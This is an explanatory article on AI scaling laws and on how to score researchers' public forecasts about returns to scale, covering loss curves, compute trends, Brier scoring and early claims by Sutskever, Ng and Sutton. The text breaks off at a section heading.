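# How well prominent AI researchers have predicted the returns to scale

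## What returns to scale means in AI

In AI, returns to scale are the improvements a model shows when its developers make it larger or give it more training data or computing power. The leading AI systems since 2012 have been neural networks, which developers have enlarged very quickly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the computing power behind the leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. Over the same period, well-known researchers have disagreed in public about how much scaling could improve AI. Some expected larger networks to keep improving until they matched people. Others expected the gains to run out early, or thought that size could never supply some essential part of intelligence.

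### Parameters, data and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for pieces of text. The network passes these numbers through layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is useless.

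Training sets the parameters. A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to make that token more probable. It moves all the parameters slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch of text, hundreds of thousands of times or more.

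Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate it at about six operations per parameter per training token, two to run the network forward and four to work out the corrections to the parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or roughly 3 × 10^23.

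### Loss and the power law

Loss is a model's average error at its training task. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability: 0 at a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, 2.3 at 10% and 4.6 at 1%. The model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a text that the developers kept out of training. It depends on the text and on how the text is split into tokens, so a loss of 0.9 at one company and 0.8 at another may not be comparable.

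As compute grows, loss tends to fall along a particular kind of curve, a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures the returns to scale. The curve applies when parameters and data grow together, because a small network can learn only so much from a vast amount of text, and a large network stays undertrained if it sees little text.

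Without a floor, loss is proportional to C^−α. If α is 0.05, the value that Kaplan and colleagues measured, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, which is a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces the loss by about 21%, and halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. A floor makes these reductions smaller. If half of the present loss is floor, ten times the compute reduces the total by only 5 or 6%.

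Compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, an exponent of 0.05 means that loss falls by about 8% every year, for as long as the growth lasts. That looks like steady progress, but the return on each additional operation shrinks rapidly. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations takes ten thousand times as much additional compute as going from 10^20 to 10^21, and reduces loss by the same 11%, from a lower starting point.

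The same returns can also look small or large depending on the unit. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 3.0 and its developers increase compute ten-thousandfold. The loss falls by 37%, to 1.89, but the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (the geometric mean) triples, from 5% to 15%.

Theorists have not settled where the pattern comes from. One suggestion was that networks inherit it from power laws in language, such as the way a few words account for most of any text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) counts against this as a full explanation. In one of its experiments, small language-model-style networks learned to predict random walks on a random graph, data that contains no power law. A power law still fitted the loss better than an exponential curve, with a squared error about 7 times smaller when network size was varied and 24 times smaller when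 the amount of data was varied. The pattern is therefore not limited to language, but extending the curve beyond the measured range still relies mostly on its having held so far.

### Why a small fall in loss may or may not bring a new ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any ability that people care about. If one token in ten thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 10% probability to giving it 90%, its loss falls by only about 0.0002, even though it now usually succeeds at arithmetic instead of usually failing. Slightly better guesses about where commas go could lower the loss by the same amount without adding any new ability.

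On long tasks, small gains in accuracy per step can produce much larger gains in the overall success rate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a fifty-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Someone who tests only the whole task therefore sees almost no success at first, then a sudden improvement.

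Real figures for this were scarce until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This last loss is about 16% lower than GPT-4's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He offered no survey of forecasts to support this sweeping claim, but it is consistent with the power law, which does not specify what a model with a loss of 0.76 can do.

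### Three places to spend compute

Developers can spend compute at three stages, and only the first shows up in the loss figures above.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. It applies the next-token training already described to very large amounts of text or other data, and it gives the model its general knowledge.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A grader scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts.

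Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Running a network forward takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that answers in 100 tokens uses about 2 × 10^13 operations. If the same model, with the same parameters, first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a thousand times as many operations.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each stage. Pachocki regards the other methods mostly as ways of harnessing an intelligence that pretraining creates. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,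 compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. (o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so inference compute contributed too.) A model with a lower loss can even score worse. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137, according to the figures from Anthropic's post in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

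"Scale alone" can therefore be meant narrowly, as more pretraining of the same kind of model with nothing else changed, or broadly, as more compute spent on neural networks in any way, including reinforcement learning and inference.

### From 2012 to late 2026

The modern period starts with the 2012 ImageNet competition, an image-recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet. All five of its guesses were wrong on 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times and took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations.

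| Date | Model | Rough training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 and its class | 1 to 4 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | above 10^26 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | Most new Claude models | below 10^26 |

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so most of the later figures are outside estimates, including Epoch AI's figure for the GPT-4 class. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lists its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, with about a billion times the compute of AlexNet's.

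Since then, the relationship between compute and capability has become less simple. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had shifted its effort to the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations each to train, including some that set new highs in capability, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's very largest models may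 have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. Better methods evidently produced some of the gains that had previously come from more compute, but how much is hard to determine.

Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5, although the models became far more capable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a decline of about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI's test set is small.

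Capability indexes changed pace at a different time from loss. After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, Epoch AI's index, which merges many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Capability rose for nearly three years while loss barely changed, and then loss fell steeply in 2026 without a matching jump in the index. METR, the research organisation where Cotra and Denain work, has offered the tentative explanation that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, which loss does not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

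### Four different claims

A researcher who says that scaling will work, or that it has hit its limit, can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

A claim about returns to scale may mean that loss will keep falling as compute grows. This is the narrowest version of the claim and the easiest to check, because it concerns one measurable number. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the largest scales they tested, though they noted that the curve has to flatten before loss reaches zero.

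A forecast may instead be about a particular ability, for example that larger models will write working programs or that they will never reason about physical objects. Such a forecast needs some way to infer ability from loss, which the power law does not provide. Pachocki made one when he wrote that further transformative capabilities should arrive as loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. The range is precise, but "transformative" does not specify a test that a model could pass or fail.

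The boldest version of the claim is that scale is enough for human-level intelligence. Someone can accept that loss will fall and many abilities will appear, yet still believe that something is missing, such as the ability to keep learning from experience after training. How well the evidence supports the claim also depends on what "scale" means. The reasoning models of 2024 support it if scale includes more than pretraining, but they fit it less well if scale means only pretraining, because a large part of their advantage came from elsewhere. The claim is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the models are not yet big enough.

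The last claim is that the industry can sustain the growth in compute. Developers have done so by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expects these trends to last through 2030, but its own data give reasons for doubt. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks that runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than the fivefold growth of the leading runs. At these rates, if the largest run used 1% of that capacity today, it would need all of it in about eleven years.

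A slowdown of this kind would not change the power law. If compute grew twofold a year instead of the current fivefold, the tenfold increase that cuts loss by 11% would take more than three years instead of about seventeen months. To outsiders, it could easily look as if scaling had stopped working.

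## Turning a public remark into a claim that can be scored

Researchers rarely make public forecasts about scaling in a form that anyone can check. They speak in interviews and talks or post on social media, usually without naming a date or a probability. Scoring such a remark takes six steps:

1. Find the original words and their date.
2. Decide which kind of claim it is: about loss, a particular ability, human-level intelligence or the growth of compute.
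3. Fix what would count as success, and by when.
4. Note any confidence that the speaker stated.
5. Look up the outcome.
6. Score the claim.

An assessor has to define what counts as a correct prediction before looking up the outcome, because someone who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a definition that gives the verdict they wanted.

### Finding the words and fixing the test

Secondary accounts often get famous predictions wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their sources in a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 1970 a reporter for *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

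Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage describes jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage. That defence seems too generous, because people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do every job. Simon's technical claim can therefore be taken as he wrote it, and it was false in 1980.

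Some remarks about scaling are conditional, such as a claim that a model will gain some new ability if developers train it with a hundred times more compute. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, count conditional statements as predictions, but if nobody trains the larger model, an assessor can't score the prediction as right or wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also warn against distorting a remark to make it testable. People tend to interpret an opponent's claim so broadly that it fails and their own so narrowly that it is safe, when they should look for the most reasonable version that evidence could refute.

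Even a remark with a number and a deadline may need interpretation before it can be scored. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, scored this as false and refused to measure it in lines of code, because a trivial script can produce any number of lines. A reader replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of the amount of code, and guessed that Amodei had meant something like 90% of economically useful code. Others took the forecast to be about Anthropic's own programmers. The reader who defended lines of code still thought Amodei was probably wrong, so the choice of measure may not have changed the verdict, though it would have decided the verdict if the true share had been closer to 90%.

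### Two readings of "cannot reason"

Suppose a researcher said in 2023 that large neural networks "cannot reason". This is a claim about an ability, but the speaker gave no deadline or probability. The assessor picks a deadline, say the end of 2025, and then has the harder task of deciding what a network would have to do to prove the speaker wrong.

Reasoning can be read as the ability to solve short, multi-step puzzles that most adults can manage with a pencil. One such puzzle asks for a sequence of 20 words containing exactly two places where a word occurs twice in a row and exactly two where a word occurs three times in a row. In 2023 jessicata thought that models might come to solve this exact puzzle, but probably not some similar one that people find easy. She later scored her forecast as false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. A reader reported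 in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, solved the puzzle on the first try. The puzzle had been public for years, so a careful assessor would also want to try fresh ones, but on this reading the 2023 remark looks wrong.

On a reliability reading, reasoning means doing demanding intellectual work dependably and in more than one field. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, made a forecast of roughly this sort in 2025. He predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One task was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. jessicata scored the prediction as correct. A reader objected that Opus 4.5 could probably manage the programming task, but one more success would still have left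 Marcus under his limit of four. If the 2023 speaker meant reliability, the remark held up.

Both readings are fair, but they lead to opposite scores for the same remark on the same date. Unless the speaker's other statements clearly favour one reading, an assessor should publish both scores. The deadline also matters, because by late 2026 OpenAI had a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, which makes the reliability reading harder to defend than it was a year earlier.

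The word "large" hides another ambiguity. If the speaker meant scale in the narrow sense, a reasoning model's success does not refute the remark.

### Brier scores and calibration

When a forecaster does state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores 0.9², or 0.81, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36. jessicata's review includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who put a 60% probability on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving, during 2025, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None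 did, so the forecast scores 0.36. If one had, it would have scored 0.16.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence: forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true belief is p and the stated probability is q, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes a claim is 60% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.24. If they say 90% to sound more impressive, their expected score worsens to 0.33.

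A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives interim results for one such exercise. The forecaster had named five things that AI systems had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, such as playing a video game as well as a ten-year-old, and five harder things with a 20% chance. If the forecaster is well calibrated, AI systems should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But five forecasts at each probability are too few for a firm verdict. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has only a 41% chance of seeing exactly four of the five 80% forecasts come true.

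Calibration compares stated probabilities with outcomes, so nobody can compute it for a researcher who never gives probabilities. Suppose a researcher makes ten unhedged predictions and seven come true. If the researcher was 70% confident in each, the calibration is perfect and the Brier score is 0.21. If the researcher was 99% confident in each, the researcher was badly overconfident and the score is 0.29. The wording of the predictions would be the same in both cases. If an assessor treats "will" as 95%, the score depends partly on that choice of number. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking for probabilities from the start.

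Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, considers Brier scores inappropriate for ordinary remarks and uses a rougher scale: two points for a clear hit, one for an ambiguous result or near miss, and none for a clear miss. Spicer had an AI model apply this scale to predictions by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The model gave the same score as human assessors on seven of ten predictions that both had scored.

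When a scale allows partial hits, the score depends a lot on how the grader chooses to count them. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil is a more extreme case. He graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked the list that an admirer had cited for the 86% and got 7%. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009 from one of Kurzweil's books. His nine direct recruits judged 42% true or weakly true, and a separate group of volunteers judged only 30% so. The lists differ, so the 7% and the 42% are not strictly comparable, but Kurzweil's own score is far above all the others.

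### How a record can mislead

People remember and quote only a forecaster's few spectacular hits or misses. Luu found that poor forecasters often pick out the few predictions that came true, or that sound vaguely like something that came true, and use them to promote their next predictions. Critics can do the same with the misses. In reply to the forum post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one reader admitted to being tempted to name Gary Marcus, but only because they disagreed with him and expected his record to look bad. The reader suggested choosing more or less at random among people who are not famous for their predictions.

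In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) reports a review he commissioned of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The reviewers collected every prediction they could find in about a third of the writers' nonfiction. Asimov got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. The equivalent for scaling would be to score everything a researcher said on the subject over a fixed period, including the dull remarks.

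Luck can also produce an impressive record. Suppose 50 commentators each answer five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 80%. Journalists will seek out that person. With ten questions instead of five, the chance that anyone in the group has a perfect record drops to about 5%.

That calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about scaling often aren't. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one commenter pointed out that a forecaster could present the continuation of Moore's law as one prediction or as many, about laptops, supercomputers and so on, which would mostly succeed or fail together. If all five questions depend on whether larger models keep improving, they amount to one question, and about 25 of the 50 coin-tossers will get all five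 right.

Hindsight makes it difficult to judge how bold a prediction was. Karnofsky's reviewers rated difficulty on a five-step scale, from things already generally known to things that no trend pointed to, but they did so decades later. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the claim about local roads as true and felt that it was trivially so, but wondered whether that feeling came from hindsight. Muehlhauser had a similar doubt about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI. He found it largely correct and impressive, but admits that he can never know how it would have read without knowing what happened over the next fifty years. The best protection is to find out what other people were predicting at the time, because a forecast that everyone shared deserves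 little credit for coming true.

Claims without a deadline distort the comparison between optimists and sceptics. If one researcher says scaling will eventually achieve something and another says it never will, only success can settle the question, and that proves the optimist right. Counting only settled cases therefore favours optimists, whoever has the better judgment. It is fairer to apply one cut-off date to both kinds of claim and list whatever remains unsettled as open.

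Forecasters also repeat predictions with later dates. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu notes that by 2016 he had moved the date back eighteen years, to 2029. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts' collection of public forecasts of human-level AI, omits repeat predictions that the same person made within ten years of each other, which prevents double counting. The earliest version is the one to keep for scoring, since keeping only the latest would erase the missed deadline.

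Financial interest is harder to correct for. Normal Tech's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* acknowledges self-serving reasons for hype, which was influencing where billions of dollars went, but adds that many researchers sincerely believe their forecasts. Sceptics dismissed neural networks for decades and turned out to be wrong, so researchers who lived through that tend to discount new doubts. Critics have interests too, and Normal Tech was promoting a book against AI hype. None of this should change a score, because a failed forecast made with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81 whoever made it. Interest matters more when judging claims whose outcome is still unknown, or guessing what a speaker has chosen to leave out.

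### Prominent voices and the rest of the field

Even a well-scored record of famous researchers' predictions covers only famous researchers. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2022, of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then estimated what share of the field would agree.

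One statement in the survey was that, with compute and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Of the respondents who took a side, 17% agreed or weakly agreed. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would, which was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

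The sample was small and uneven. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who met that requirement. About 58% were in the United States, 73% worked in academia, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. The guesses were also coarse, because respondents chose between bands of 20 percentage points. Rounding can't explain a gap of 30 points, but a sample with more industry researchers might have agreed more often.

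Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the field believed. They did not ask whose statements had shaped the guesses, so it is plausible but not established that prominent voices influenced them. Someone who relied on the field's impression of itself in 2022 would have overestimated support for this strong view of scaling almost threefold.

The 17% figure is not evidence that the view is wrong. The statement is limited to problems in language processing, and nobody can score it yet because it covers the rest of the century. Most respondents (57%) still agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. A majority also made a prediction that can be checked in 2030 and may turn out to be wrong. They (61%) thought it likely that at least one of that year's five most-cited systems would draw clear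 inspiration from the past fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could understand language, but no later event could settle who was right, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined.

A similar gap existed fifty years earlier. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser cites, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within twenty years, and 42% said more than fifty.

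### What earlier reviews found

Reviews of past AI predictions have mostly looked at dates for human-level AI and found the predictions to be poor. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. They reduced each of those 95 to a single year and found that they were often fifty years apart, so most of them must be wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, does not hold. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority as recording whether the person making it was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, 54% of researchers working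 on artificial general intelligence had placed it 10 to 25 years away, against 27% of other AI researchers, though the samples were small.

The collection has other weaknesses. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not about general AI, and added some that were missing, which brought the total from 95 predictions to 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from them. AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys roughly matched the statements and the rest gave dates about a decade later, which suggests that people with exciting forecasts are more likely to volunteer them.

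Muehlhauser finds less hype in the history of AI than is usually described. He places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, and found few experts after that who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The early failed predictions came from a handful of people over less than two decades, so they are a weak reason to discount what AI researchers say about scaling now.

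Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts is more useful here than their statistics. They argue that experts judge well when they get quick feedback, which nobody who forecast human-level AI in the 1960s got. Forecasts about the next generation of models are easier to learn from because they can be checked within a year or two. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people predict progress fairly well when it takes only work and money, but not when it needs a new idea. A forecast that more compute will lower loss is of the first kind, but a forecast that it will bring human-level intelligence also assumes that no new idea is needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that people who extrapolated from computing power often didn't defend that assumption.

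## Early claims that larger networks would keep improving, 2012 to 2020

AlexNet's victory in 2012 convinced most computer-vision researchers that neural networks worked, but it did not show how much better a network a thousand times larger would be. Over the next eight years, a handful of researchers said publicly that making networks larger would keep improving them, some very prominent ones doubted it, and a few teams measured how performance changed with size.

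### Sutskever's tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and then joined Google, made the boldest claims. He ended a talk in December 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with a slide on which he guaranteed success to anyone who trained a very big network on a very big dataset. He gave his reasons a month later in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*.

Sutskever argued that a large neural network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognise a face or an object, if its connections have the right values. Human neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a chain of neurons has time for only about ten firings in a tenth of a second. The brain must therefore do these tasks in about ten steps, with a great many neurons working in parallel at each one. A layer of an artificial network is also one parallel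 step. The brain does these tasks without being impossibly large, so the network need not be impossibly large either.

This shows at most that a good network exists. Training still has to find that network, and Sutskever had no theory of why it would. In a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he called the success of simple training methods an empirical fact that no theorem explained. He had also trained networks to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and succeeded with 25 and 29 bits but never with 31.

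He also estimated how much data a network needs. If each of N parameters takes up 32 bits, the network has at most 2^(32N) possible settings. A 1984 result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant implies that error on new cases will be close to error on the training cases once there are more than about 32N training cases, the logarithm of that number. For AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, this comes to about 1.9 billion pictures, though it was trained on only 1.2 million. The rule gives an amount of data that is certainly enough, but networks have worked with far less.

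Sutskever attached several limits to his claim. He called the ten-layer argument a plausible hypothesis, since real neurons might be more powerful than artificial ones, and he thought nobody could tell in advance whether a network would solve a given problem. Most importantly, his claim was about supervised learning, in which people label every training example with the right answer. He wrote that learning was "completely impossible" without a large, clean dataset of this kind. Learning from unlabelled data was a mystery to him. He said so again in an August 2015 interview, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), and added that no important application yet depended on it. Some people who repeated his claim kept its limits. *Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), a set of lecture slides adapted from Sutskever's, promises success to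 anyone with enough labelled examples, a big enough network and the money for graphics chips.

Sutskever was mostly right about perception. In December 2015 a Microsoft network cut the ImageNet error rate to 3.6%, against about 5% for a person who had practised the task, though it had 152 layers and so did not test his claim about ten-layer networks. Networks were still more brittle than people. In 2019 Barbu and colleagues at MIT photographed household objects from odd angles and in odd places for the ObjectNet test, and the accuracy of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. Networks trained on billions of captioned pictures later closed much of that gap, as Sutskever would have expected. But his claim that "success is guaranteed" is hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on too little data.

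Sutskever was wrong about labels, because in 2015 he did not expect that models would learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text. The GPT models later did so at OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. His 2015 remarks are therefore weaker evidence of foresight about language models than they look. Interconnects credits him with seeing the truth of deep learning better in 2015 than plenty of people did ten years later, which is fair for the general approach. He also told Beyer that models able to take more steps in sequence should do better still, and he singled out attention, a mechanism that lets a network choose which parts of its input to use. Two years later attention became the core of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT. But he gave no date for his predictions and no way to test them.

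How bold was he? In the same interview he remarked that "nowadays, everybody knows" that a big network and a lot of data are the way to solve a problem. If everybody knew, he deserves little credit for saying so in 2015. He deserves more for having believed it before AlexNet, when his own supervisor did not. In a 2024 interview summarised in 21CTO's *Geoff Hinton on Scaling Laws, Multimodal AI, and the Future of Intelligence*, Geoffrey Hinton recalled taking Sutskever's faith in bigger models for an excuse, and conceded that it had turned out to be true. (Sutskever has since changed his emphasis. The Decoder reports his view that an "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025.)

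### Ng's bet and Sutton's lesson

Andrew Ng came to the same belief from small experiments. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng (2024) recalls that scaling was controversial some fifteen years earlier. Around 2008, according to Ng, Yoshua Bengio, who later shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, advised him to invent algorithms rather than bet on scale. Ng went ahead because of results from his group at Stanford, especially a diagram by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee in which several kinds of model all became more accurate as they grew. He presented the diagram in 2010 and says it was the main reason he started Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, with scaling as its first goal.

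This evidence isn't enough to conclude that Bengio was wrong. It is Ng's recollection of a private conversation, written sixteen years later, after Ng had turned out to be right. Bengio's advice may even have been sensible for a university group with a 2008 budget. Ng's own belief is better documented because he acted on it.

Google Brain's first famous result came in 2012, when Quoc Le, Ng and colleagues trained a network on 16,000 processor cores. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* attributed the advance to "just" throwing more computation at the problem. The network learned from ten million unlabelled YouTube stills and, after some labelled training, reached 15.8% accuracy on a version of ImageNet with about 20,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best. AlexNet, which followed a few months later and was trained with labels on only two graphics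 cards, had far more influence, and researchers copied its approach. The two networks' scores are not comparable because they come from different tests.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the broadest case for computation in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from March 2019. He looked back over seventy years of AI and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while and satisfied them. Then those programs lost out to general methods that could use ever more computation, which he identified as search and learning.

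The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still building in knowledge, but now through the design of the network. The most successful vision networks, for example, apply the same small filter at every position in a picture because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears.

Sutton's essay is mostly about the past. It forecasts that the pattern will continue, but it sets no deadline and doesn't mention language models. Later events fit the forecast well if scale includes computation used for search as well as learning. A reasoning model gets its parameters from learning, and its long chains of trial and error resemble search. GPT-3 fits less well than people often assume because it learned by imitating human writing, and Sutton himself has since criticised language models for this. The essay was good advice in 2019 for someone choosing what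 to work on, but its forecast is too vague to deserve much credit.

### Hinton and Marcus

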